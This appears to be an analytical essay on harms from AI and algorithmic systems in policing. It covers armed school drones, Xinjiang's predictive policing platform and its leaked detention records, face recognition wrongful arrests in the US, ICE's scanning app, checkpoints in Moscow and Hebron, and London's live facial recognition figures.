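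A staff member presses an alarm button, which alerts pilots in a control room in Austin. The pilots fly the drones through the building using live video and detailed maps, and aim to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, says in Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025) that the drone then sounds a siren and the pilot orders the person to drop the gun and lie down, using pepper spray if the person refuses. The drone can also ram someone at 60 miles an hour.

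By late July 2026 nobody had used the drones in a real shooting, so their benefits and harms were untested. The security consultant Curtis Lavarello told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might hit a fleeing student, or mistake a police officer for the attacker after a false alarm. The drones can break some windows, but they can't get through closed doors. Blad quotes another consultant, Michael Dorn, who points out that several teachers may press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to locate a fast-moving gunman.

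### The case that these weapons save lives

Supporters of remote weapons argue that distance prevents deaths on both sides. Michal Mor, chief executive of Smart Shooter, which built the Al-Aroub turrets, told McNeil that the system reduces casualties by keeping soldiers away from violence and making their shots more accurate. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works at a Washington think tank, agreed that automated systems could reduce violence because they have no emotions and aim better. He also warned that without international norms, such systems would eventually use deadly force.

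The argument about aim has some support in the injury data. If eye injuries usually end in blindness and limb injuries rarely cause permanent disability, a turret that reliably hit people in the legs could prevent much of the recorded damage. Better aim would help less with projectiles that fly unpredictably or a cartridge that scatters twelve balls, and it would not reduce the harm from tear gas, which was the main complaint in Al-Aroub. An army that makes this argument could test it by publishing where the turret's shots land and what injuries they cause.

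The argument for using drones in schools is that they could respond faster than police. Marston says that most of the shooting in an attack happens in the first two minutes, while police usually take several minutes to arrive. In Uvalde, officers waited for more than an hour before they entered the classroom. A drone that distracted a gunman for even 30 seconds could give children time to escape, which would justify a burn from pepper gel or a broken rib. The digital rights group EFF calls it dangerous to antagonise an active shooter with a small drone. That is a serious worry, though there is less room to make matters worse when the gunman is already killing people.

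The school trials are unlikely to show whether the drones save lives. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths across the United States in 2026 by 21 May. The country has roughly 100,000 public schools, so at that rate nine average schools would together have about one shooting every 300 years. Florida plans to measure violent incidents and response times and to survey whether people feel safer, which may show whether the drones are quick or popular.

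The pilots are more likely to face something less deadly. Marston says the drones are for potentially lethal situations and would not break up a schoolyard fight, but could respond if a student pulled a knife. That line is reasonable, since a knife can kill, but it means the typical target may be a frightened teenager whom a teacher could perhaps have talked down.

A strict rule could preserve most of the benefit by allowing the weapon only where an officer would otherwise have been entitled to shoot. Axon's narrow trial had a rule of this kind, and four of the twelve board members who voted thought it was worth trying. But such a rule is hard to keep to. Police departments often introduce Tasers to reduce shootings, yet Chicago's rules let officers use them on anyone who actively resisted arrest.

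### Proposals to ban armed police machines

The campaign group Amnesty International wants states to rule out autonomous weapons in policing, including less-lethal ones. Its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement*, defines these weapons much as the Red Cross does. Like Human Rights Watch, Amnesty argues that lawful police force requires human judgement, and that victims may have nobody to hold responsible.

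Amnesty also argues that better engineering would not help. A machine with fixed instructions cannot keep reassessing whether force is still necessary, as an officer must, but one that adapts to subtle changes in people's behaviour becomes unpredictable, which in Amnesty's view puts it outside meaningful human control.

Amnesty slightly overstates this dilemma. Engineers could let a machine adapt only by using less force, for example by holding fire when someone raises their hands. That would make its unpredictability less dangerous. The machine would still lack the judgement to decide whether force was justified in the first place, which is Amnesty's main objection.

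Like the Red Cross, Amnesty wants to ban weapons triggered by the presence of people, however slight the injury. The treaty it proposes would also prohibit weapons that use human characteristics to identify targets. Police use weapons almost exclusively against people, so the treaty would keep autonomous weapons out of policing altogether. Amnesty also warns that police could easily connect such weapons to the biometric databases they already hold, which would bring any bias in face recognition into decisions about force.

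Amnesty's ban would not affect the turrets or the school drones, because a person gives the command to fire. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), a guide from EFF, addresses bills that target the arming of police machines. A ban on arming would also cover remote-controlled machines, for which there is already evidence of harm. It would also give up any lives those machines might save, a drawback that Amnesty's narrower ban mostly avoids. Legislators who choose the broader ban would need to define carefully whom it covers, because the people who fly the school drones work for a private company, not the police.

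## Xinjiang's predictive policing platform

Police can also use software that controls no weapon to choose whom to detain. An unusually well-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a database and alert system in Xinjiang, a region of about 26 million people in north-west China. About 45% of them are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak their own Turkic language. Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the platform using police procurement notices dating back to August 2016. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, built the platform.

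The platform followed serious violence. Uyghur rioters killed nearly 200 people in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). In 2014 the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism. From 2017 officials sent large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims to what the government calls vocational education and training centres and former detainees often call camps.

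### How the platform picks people out

Officials use the platform through a phone app. For Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the security company Cure53 reverse-engineered a November 2017 version of the app and recovered many of its screens and menus.

The platform gathers data from cameras, some of which recognise faces, and from devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Gates at some checkpoints collect identifiers from people's phones without their knowledge as they walk through. The platform also uses electricity records and data from petrol stations, where drivers have to swipe their identity cards. During home visits or street checks, officials enter details including a person's height, blood type, bank account and political affiliation. The system links all of this to the person's national identity number.

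Much of the platform seems to run on simple "if this, then investigate" rules. Software this basic might not count as an AI system under the European Union's AI Act.

| What triggers an alert | What the officer has to find out |
|---|---|
| A household uses an "unusual" amount of electricity | Whether new appliances, building work or farming explain it |
| Someone other than the registered owner buys petrol for a car | Why the driver and the owner differ |
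| A phone, identity card or vehicle drops out of the records | Where it went and why |
| A person stays abroad "too long" | Where they went, why, and whom they know there |
| A person's relative gets a new phone number | Why the relative changed it |

The app also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, and habits such as avoiding the front door. A few rules concern religion, such as donating to a mosque, but most do not mention religion or ethnicity, and the platform appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang. But the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), cites reports that police systematically checked members of ethnic minorities at roadblocks while other travellers used "green channels".

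When a rule applies, the central system sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. In an electricity case, the official sees the dates and meter readings, questions the household and picks an explanation from a menu. The official then records whether the police should investigate further. Supervisors can assign these tasks through the app, which scores officials on how well they complete them.

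Alerts at checkpoints leave less time for questions. If a face, card or phone matches a record, the officer's screen shows which action to take. Human Rights Watch found three possible actions in the code: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) describes a case in which the system matched a number plate on camera to a Uyghur driver's identity number and automatically alerted the nearest police station, marking him for "immediate arrest" because of his links abroad.

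The platform is an autonomous system when it selects people for investigation. Detention is harder to classify because officials evaluated the people it flagged and decided whether to send them to a camp. The classification depends on how much weight officials gave the flag.

Human Rights Watch had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so its analysis shows what officials had to do, but not how often they did it or, for the most part, how the central system works. An app can also contain unused code. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used face recognition from the company Megvii, then issued a correction after confirming that this code did not work.

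### The detainees on the Aksu list

A leaked spreadsheet lists more than 2,000 detainees in Aksu prefecture. An anonymous source gave it to Radio Free Asia, and Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed it. Its columns include the date of each detention, the reason for it and the batch in which the platform flagged the person.

One entry concerns a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T. The platform flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The entry lists the length of the calls to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached Ms. T's sister.

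Officials detained other people for studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off their phones or being young and "untrustworthy". They gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of the people on the list, but did not accuse any of them of committing, supporting or planning violence. About four in five of that group were detained because a relative had either downloaded or shared forbidden material or been detained for terrorism or extremism.

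The list is probably genuine. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it, and two outside experts thought its language and details matched other official records. However, a search of China's incomplete database of court verdicts found none of the 20 people whose crimes the list names.

But the list covers only detainees from part of one prefecture, so it cannot show what share of flagged people the police left alone. It also includes only the reasons officials chose to write down, which may differ from why they acted.

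### One week in June 2017

A leaked police bulletin fills part of that gap because it counts flagged people as well as detainees. It is one of the China Cables, secret documents that ICIJ published in 2019. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June. That week, the platform sent local authorities the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

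| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

Excluding the last two rows, officials had dealt with 18,485 people and locked up 89% of them. The bulletin's explanations for the difficult cases include people who had moved away, phones registered under false names, and other people using the documents of the dead. It also describes public officials and university students as difficult to handle.

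James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the China Cables matched the official templates in every respect. In the English translation, the prefecture figures for flagged people add up to 200 more than the stated total, but those for camps and criminal detentions add up exactly.

The bulletin gives no reasons for individual detentions. It covers one week early in the campaign, in the part of Xinjiang with the largest ethnic minority population, so multiplying its figures by 52 would not give a sound estimate for the year.

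### Software, quotas and officers

A detention rate of 89% suggests officials usually acted on a flag. The bulletin also told them to choose among criminal detention, a camp, interrogation and surveillance according to the "harmful weights" of each person's tags, and said that multiple tags could call for harsher treatment. The translation leaves it unclear whether software or officials set these weights. Either way, the tags were meant to influence how officials treated people as well as whom they visited.

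But officials also had orders to detain large numbers of people. In 2019 an official who had helped to run the platform told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had introduced arrest quotas. Officials then began to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people who argued in the neighbourhood, and accused them of extremism. Some former detainees told OHCHR that the only explanation they got was that they were on a list or that officials had a quota to fill.

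The app used simple rules and officials evaluated each case, so Mulvenon's claim to ICIJ that the platform substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement seems too strong. But these evaluations offered little protection. According to the same official, when the platform was new, the police and the village committee detained anyone an evaluator called suspicious. Later, tired evaluators asked leading questions ("you were working the fields?"), ticked the box and rarely marked anyone as suspicious. Hasty checks could therefore put people in a camp or keep them out of one, depending on what officials wanted at the time.

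Most plausibly, political orders and quotas largely determined how many people officials detained, while the platform helped determine which people. Without it, officers would still have filled their quotas, as the random arrests suggest, but would have struggled to find 24,412 names in a week. The platform also supplied a ready-made reason for each arrest. Data from a similar district with quotas but no platform would test this better, but no such comparison is public.

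### The Chinese government's account

The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news". The government says the centres were schools that taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people drawn towards extremism. It says attendees could join or leave freely, and that the last attendees graduated in 2019. It also says Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since 2016. In *Xinjiang Situation* (Sun, 2020), a report from the state broadcaster CGTN, regional officials dismiss as slander the claim that local authorities installed cameras to supervise religious people.

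The earlier attacks killed many people, and governments may lawfully watch suspects, so the security argument deserves weight. But by the government's own dates, the attacks stopped in 2016, before the main wave of referrals to the centres began in April 2017. The centres might have helped to prevent new attacks, but they can't explain why the earlier ones ended. The lack of attacks also doesn't show that anyone needed to detain a woman because her sister had phoned from abroad.

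OHCHR's assessment contradicts the claim that people attended freely. The office interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities there. None of those who had been in the centres could leave or go home for a visit, and none had a lawyer. Two-thirds of the former detainees described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment. The office also used Chinese laws, statistics and policy papers, and never relied on a leaked document as the only source for a finding.

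The UN human rights office's 2022 assessment of Xinjiang concluded that officials had carried out large-scale arbitrary detention from at least 2017 to 2019, and that this may constitute crimes against humanity. It also found that the authorities could automatically monitor behaviour such as contacting people abroad and flag it to police, who might then send the person to a detention centre. It did not estimate how many detentions began with a flag.

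OHCHR could not confirm the total number of detainees or whether the centres had closed, but it found signs of a shift from the centres to prisons. Xinjiang's courts sentenced 86,655 people to terms of five years or more in 2017, about ten times as many as in 2016, although that figure covers all crimes.

China rejected the assessment. Liu Yuyin, a spokesperson for its mission in Geneva, said that it "smears and slanders China", presumed guilt and deliberately ignored official material, according to CGTN (2022). The last charge is hard to reconcile with the assessment's many citations of official material. OHCHR had also asked the government for specific data in March 2021 and received no formal response.

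### Life under watch without detention

The platform affected many more people than the camps held. According to ICIJ, officials received orders in another bulletin to screen almost 2 million users of the file-sharing app Zapya for links to terrorist groups. Common estimates put the camp population at up to about a million, so at least half of these users were probably never in a camp. The authorities also collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65.

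Officials also watched people inside their homes. From early 2018 they stayed with families for at least five days every two months, under a programme that the government says promotes ethnic unity. People told OHCHR that they could not refuse the visits, and that they could not pray or speak their own language while the officials were there. Several women described sexual harassment by male officials.

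The platform also restricted where people could go. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in police detention. A week after his release, he set off an alarm at a shopping mall, and the police advised him to stay away from public places. When he asked whether he should just stay at home, an officer agreed. Another former detainee, Nur, said that relatives' identity cards had set off alarms at checkpoints ever since the police took Nur away. One person's arrest could therefore restrict relatives' movement too.

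Other people restricted their own behaviour and speech. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes Vera Zhou, a student who learned to pass as a member of the Han majority outside her home precinct by pretending she had forgotten her identity card. When she forgot to do this at a mall in 2019, an alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. Residents told Human Rights Watch that nobody knew which phone content was illegal, and many avoided saying anything substantial to their families or neighbours. One man abroad told OHCHR that he had lost touch with his wife, his children and more than 30 other relatives, who had changed their numbers or refused his calls for fear of reprisals.

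OHCHR concluded that intimidation and reprisals probably had a serious chilling effect on free expression and family life. Interviews show that people censored themselves, but not how many. Interviewees who reached safety abroad may also differ from people who stayed. It is hard to separate fear of the cameras from fear of the camps, though experiments on surveillance elsewhere can isolate the effect of being watched.

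People can also lose opportunities because of the platform's data. Human Rights Watch found government reports of officials using the data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief.

### Newer AI in Chinese policing

The detailed records of flags and detentions date from 2017 to 2019, and Chinese police have since bought much more capable technology. In a RAND study, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Mei (2026) finds that the Communist Party increasingly relies on artificial intelligence for internal security, and warns that this may create new vulnerabilities even as it removes old ones.

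Procurement records give some idea of how far the technology has spread. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study in which Mishel Kondi of the research group C4ADS used more than 300,000 government and company procurement records to examine digital surveillance in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Such records show what officials ordered but not whether it worked. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which analyzed some 76,000 procurement notices from across China, found that coordination between systems was partial at best and that their effectiveness was uncertain.

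Companies say some of their newer products can detect what people feel. At a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, exhibitors displayed cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and "core motivation", as Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*. Their sales pitch is poor evidence that the cameras can read motives, but even inaccurate cameras could do harm. Someone whom the old platform flagged over a phone call could at least explain the call. Disproving a machine's reading of one's motives is much harder, and an officer with a quota has little reason to doubt that reading.

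*AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) predicts that AI will help enforce a law that took effect in mid-2026. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. The paper argues that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. Xinjiang's experience lends this prediction some support. The older platform produced more alerts than officials could properly check, and some residents escaped detention because an exhausted official waved them through. If software took over the checks, residents could lose that accidental protection.

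### Deaths in the official figures

A casualty count would include some of this harm. In April 2021 the authorities said they had confirmed the existence of 10,708 people listed in the Xinjiang Victims Database, which families abroad use to look for missing relatives. They said 238 of them had died of "diseases and other causes", but did not say how many had died in custody. OHCHR received allegations of suspicious deaths in detention but could not verify them. Mihrigul Tursun, a former detainee, told a US commission she had seen nine women die. Some injuries from torture would presumably also be serious enough to include in the count.

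Yet the camps could have done most of their harm without killing anyone, and a count of deaths would have missed that harm. The secret manual that ICIJ published instructed staff to "never allow abnormal deaths", but also to double-lock the dormitory doors and keep people for at least a year.

The people OHCHR interviewed had generally spent between two and 18 months in the centres. If everyone sent to a camp in that week of June 2017 stayed for only two months, together they lost about 2,600 years of liberty. None of that time would count towards a threshold like California's. Its single-incident rule would probably also exclude any deaths or injuries that followed, because they would have happened a few at a time, in different camps and on different days. Families who hid their prayers from a visiting official, or stopped answering calls from abroad, would not be counted either.

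The public figures have the same bias towards counting deaths rather than detentions. The government gave a number for deaths among the people in the database, but told a UN committee that it could not say how many people were in the centres because they were "continuously coming and going". Its officials had counted 15,683 new arrivals in a single week in a document they marked secret.

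## Face recognition in street policing

The platform in Xinjiang combined face recognition with phone, petrol and electricity records. Police elsewhere often use face recognition by itself, either to put a name to a photograph or to look for wanted people in a crowd. It can harm people by misidentifying them, but also by identifying them correctly, for instance when it helps police find someone who joined a peaceful protest. More accurate software would lead to fewer wrongful arrests, but it would also make protesters easier to find.

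### From a similarity score to a list of candidates

Face recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on file. Each comparison gives a similarity score, and in a criminal investigation the officer usually receives the highest-scoring faces as a list of candidates. In a Cleveland murder case, police testified that a search had produced "multiple photos of multiple people", according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Ohio.

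A similarity score of 93% does not mean there is a 93% chance that two faces belong to the same person. If the culprit's photo isn't on file, the search can still return whoever looks most like the culprit, and a larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike. James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, guessed that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers used nothing else. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes this remark in a wrongful arrest lawsuit against Detroit.

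Live face recognition compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers when a similarity score passes a set threshold. Because very few passers-by are on the list, most alerts can be wrong even when the error rate is low. Suppose a million people pass the cameras, 100 are on the watchlist, and the system spots 90 of those. The table shows the result for two rates of false alerts.

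| | 1 false alert per 1,000 people | 1 false alert per 250,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts | About 1,000 | 4 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | 92% | 4% |

At an error rate of one in a thousand, the system would flag about 11 innocent people for every wanted one. The rate in the last column comes from the London Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, which reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year. Police can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but the system then misses more of the people on the list, so correct alerts would fall rather than stay at 90 as they do in the table.

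### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Yu and Wessler name 14 people in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* whom American police wrongly arrested between 2019 and 2025 after a false face recognition match. Jalil Richardson and Alain Vizcay Osorio, who are not on that list, bring the total to at least 16. Other counts are lower, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, for example, gives at least nine as of March 2026.

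The full number of wrongful arrests is unknown because police rarely have to disclose that they used face recognition, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. New York public defenders know of another man, whom police detained for a month in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. The New York police deny making any false arrests based on face matches.

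Calculating an error rate from these counts would also require the number of searches. By mid-2022, 263 police departments were using a single Florida system, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The known wrongful arrests may therefore be a very small share of all searches.

The time people lost in custody ranged from hours to more than a year. Detroit police detained Robert Williams for 30 hours and Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours (Sanford, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Is Putting Innocent People at Risk of Being Incarcerated*). Another man spent 17 months behind bars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman wanted by police in North Dakota, spent six months in jail (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Richardson was held for 86 days in two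 states and told a television station that he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children as a result. Time cards had shown him at work 400 miles from the crime when it took place (Lancaster, 2026, *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*).

Police could have caught many of these errors with simple checks. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the carjacking suspect was not. In New York, Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, officers did not wait for the results of fingerprint and DNA tests.

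Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after a face recognition search that the police did not run themselves. A bank investigator sent a fraud suspect's picture to a national mailing list, and someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county about the software, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" the suspect. Detectives compared the photographs by eye and did not check whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, had been in Maryland.

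Asking a witness to confirm a match may add little evidence. The software picks someone who resembles the culprit, and the police then show that person's photo to a witness alongside photos of people who look less similar. The witness naturally picks the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to such line-ups. The ACLU (2024) called these identifications "inherently suggestive" in a brief in Woodruff's case.

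A judge can catch a misidentification before an arrest only if the police disclose the weaknesses in the evidence. In Robert Dillon's case, a restaurant worker picked his photo from a line-up and said the suspect was a regular customer, although Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer's warrant application omitted that distance, the poor quality of the image and a number-plate search that placed Dillon's vehicles outside the county.

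Police rules often treat a face match as only a lead, but the officers in these cases let the match largely determine whom they arrested. The search therefore worked much like a recommendation that takes effect by default. Much of the blame falls on the officers, but a department that gives them the software can foresee that some will trust it too much.

Courts and legislators have begun to limit police use of face recognition. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit against a Kentucky detective proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar law, and more than 20 cities and other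 jurisdictions ban police face recognition altogether.

Detroit's face recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The ACLU's list contains three Detroit arrests up to February 2023 and none since. That is encouraging, but the drop in searches could explain it even if officers check matches no more carefully than before.

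Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face recognition match are Black. Many algorithms have shown racial bias in US government tests, but the best now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update. Better algorithms should therefore reduce one source of error, but detectives may still fail to check alibis.

### Immigration officers' phones

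Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify in 2025. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches 200 million images and shows the person's name, nationality and any deportation order, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the databases behind the app held more than 1.2 billion face images, and that officers were using the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

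Officials confirmed more than 100,000 uses of Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition app by early January 2026, according to MEAWW's *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech* (2026). At a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand, that would mean about 100 wrong identifications.

ICE and CBP's face-recognition app is meant to check identity but cannot verify it, according to a report carried in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. Yet *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* quotes a statement that ICE officials consider a match a "definitive" determination of someone's status and say an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. An officer who followed that advice could detain a citizen carrying proof of citizenship.

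The app also affects people it identifies correctly. Nobody can refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens. A protester scanned once may stay in the database long after the protest.

The government also made a version for local police, which hides the person's details and directs the officer either to let them go or to contact ICE. The officer would have little information with which to question that instruction. Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group, says it is unclear whether any police department uses this version.

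### A protester in the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, identified him in less than two days and arrested him at a metro station a week after his protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not notifying the authorities in advance. These facts come from *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against Russia.

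Glukhin had trouble proving that police used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. He said officers had told him that the metro's cameras identified him. The court accepted his account because police had identified him so quickly and the government offered no other explanation.

The judges found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. He had blocked no traffic, damaged nothing and hurt nobody, and his offence was not a crime under Russian law. The judges held that live face recognition requires the highest level of justification, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights before the ruling, and its government had not communicated with the court since March 2022.

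If the court was right that police used face recognition to find Glukhin, the software identified the right man. A lower error rate would not have helped him, but a rule against using face recognition for minor, peaceful offences would have protected him. The judgment does not establish such a rule for every protest. Cocito (2024) points out in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the court treated the technology as highly intrusive but not inherently incompatible with fundamental rights. The judges said they were deciding only whether its use against Glukhin was justified. European governments can therefore still argue that detailed rules and strong safeguards make their own systems lawful, and the EU's AI Act allows some police uses on that basis.

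### Checkpoints in Hebron

The Israeli army has installed a remote-controlled turret in Hebron, and it also uses face recognition there, which can affect whether someone reaches work or a doctor. The army's Red Wolf system scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints and adds them to its databases, according to Amnesty International's *Israel/OPT* (2023). The system can block someone who has no record in it.

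Checkpoint 56 has two turnstiles beneath a large barrier with at least 24 cameras on the outside. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* reports that Palestinians depend on this crossing for most goods, services, work, schooling and health care, and that they are the only racial group living in the area that must use such checkpoints.

Red Wolf shows soldiers a green, yellow or red code that guides them on whether to let someone through, question them or arrest them, Jordan News reports. When the system doesn't recognise a face, soldiers add that person's details. Amnesty found strong evidence that Red Wolf is linked to Wolf Pack, a database that records Palestinians' addresses, their relatives and whether the authorities want to question them. Soldiers can search Wolf Pack on their phones through an app called Blue Wolf, according to Amnesty International UK's *Israel using previously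 unreported facial recognition system automate apartheid*.

A soldier at the checkpoint may be able to override the colour Red Wolf shows. But a resident the system doesn't recognise still has to persuade a soldier before going home, while someone in Moscow could at least walk past the cameras without waiting for permission.

Only Palestinian residents must go through the scanners. An army may have good reasons to check identities where it fears attacks, and a working face scan might be quicker than a paper check, but neither point explains why other residents are not scanned. Even if Red Wolf recognised every face perfectly, it would still restrict Palestinians' movements, and the army could enforce those restrictions more consistently. Amnesty's evidence includes witness testimony, which can establish that such restrictions happen but not how often soldiers turn people away or the system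 makes mistakes.

### Evidence of chilling effects

Some of the harm in Moscow and Hebron falls on people who are never arrested or turned back. The judges in Glukhin's case wrote that using face recognition against peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect", but did not try to measure it. A report quoted in the judgment describes Russian police bringing charges against protesters more than six months after an event, so people who got home safely still have reason to worry.

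The best-known measurement is of online reading, in Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), which studied 32 months of traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. In June 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views then fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, and their earlier upward trend reversed. Penney checked other groups of articles to see whether traffic had fallen across Wikipedia.

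This is evidence of a change in what people did, so it is more persuasive than a survey about what they might do. But Penney could not randomly assign some readers to learn about the surveillance. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had drawn attention to terrorism, so some of the later fall may reflect fading interest.

In a 2016 experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the government might monitor what they did online. She then asked participants how willing they would be to comment on an invented Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made some people less willing to speak when they thought others disagreed with them, but the effect depended on their attitudes to surveillance. The sample was small, and participants faced no consequences for saying they would stay silent.

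Neither study involved cameras, so the 20% to 30% fall is not an estimate of how many people avoid protests because of face recognition. The evidence on cameras is mostly testimony. A Palestinian resident of East Jerusalem told Amnesty, "Every time I see a camera, I feel anxious", according to Gizmodo.

When police introduce face recognition cameras, they could help researchers measure how many people stay away. Researchers could compare attendance at similar events with and without announced face recognition, or count pedestrians before and after the cameras arrive. They would need to count lawful visitors separately from people avoiding arrest, whom the cameras may be meant to deter.

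### The police case

London has the strongest published figures in favour of live face recognition. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests with it between September 2024 and September 2025, and more than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. By then it had led to over 1,400 arrests in total, and police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the people arrested, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Total arrests have since passed 2,100.

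Victims may benefit greatly if the cameras find a rapist who would otherwise have stayed free for months. These figures are counts of arrests, though, and police already suspected or wanted the people on the watchlist. To estimate how many crimes the cameras solved or prevented, researchers would need to know how many of those people officers would have found anyway, and how soon.

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Metropolitan Police tried static cameras in Croydon, in south London, which led to more than 170 arrests. Crime fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences involving violence against women and girls fell by 21%, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The cameras may explain part of these falls, but a comparison with the previous year cannot rule out a wider drop in crime, or show whether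 there were fewer offenders or just fewer people in the street. Figures from similar areas without cameras would help.

The force's record on false alerts is impressive. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the system wrongly flagged ten people from September 2024 to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them, and no false alert led to an arrest. Eight of the ten were Black. Ten is a small number, but even if half of all passers-by had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among the ten only about one time in 18. A fairer test would use the ethnic mix of the people who actually passed the cameras.

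London's figures and the American wrongful arrests are compatible because the police use face recognition for different tasks, so success in London is weak evidence that the American use is safe. London police use cameras to look for people on a chosen watchlist, and an officer can check a match in person before making an arrest. An American detective may start with a grainy picture of a stranger, search a huge database and obtain a warrant for someone hundreds of miles away.

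London's cameras scanned roughly 3,000 faces for each arrest. The figures don't include people who stay away because of the cameras. Leaving them aside, someone who thinks a momentary scan does no harm will see little wrong with that ratio, especially if police delete the data at once.

In 2026 the force won a court challenge to its use of live face recognition. By November it had started piloting phone-based face recognition with 100 officers, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026). If those phones search a large collection of photographs instead of a short watchlist, the street cameras' error rate will not apply to them.

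## The US immigration detention algorithm

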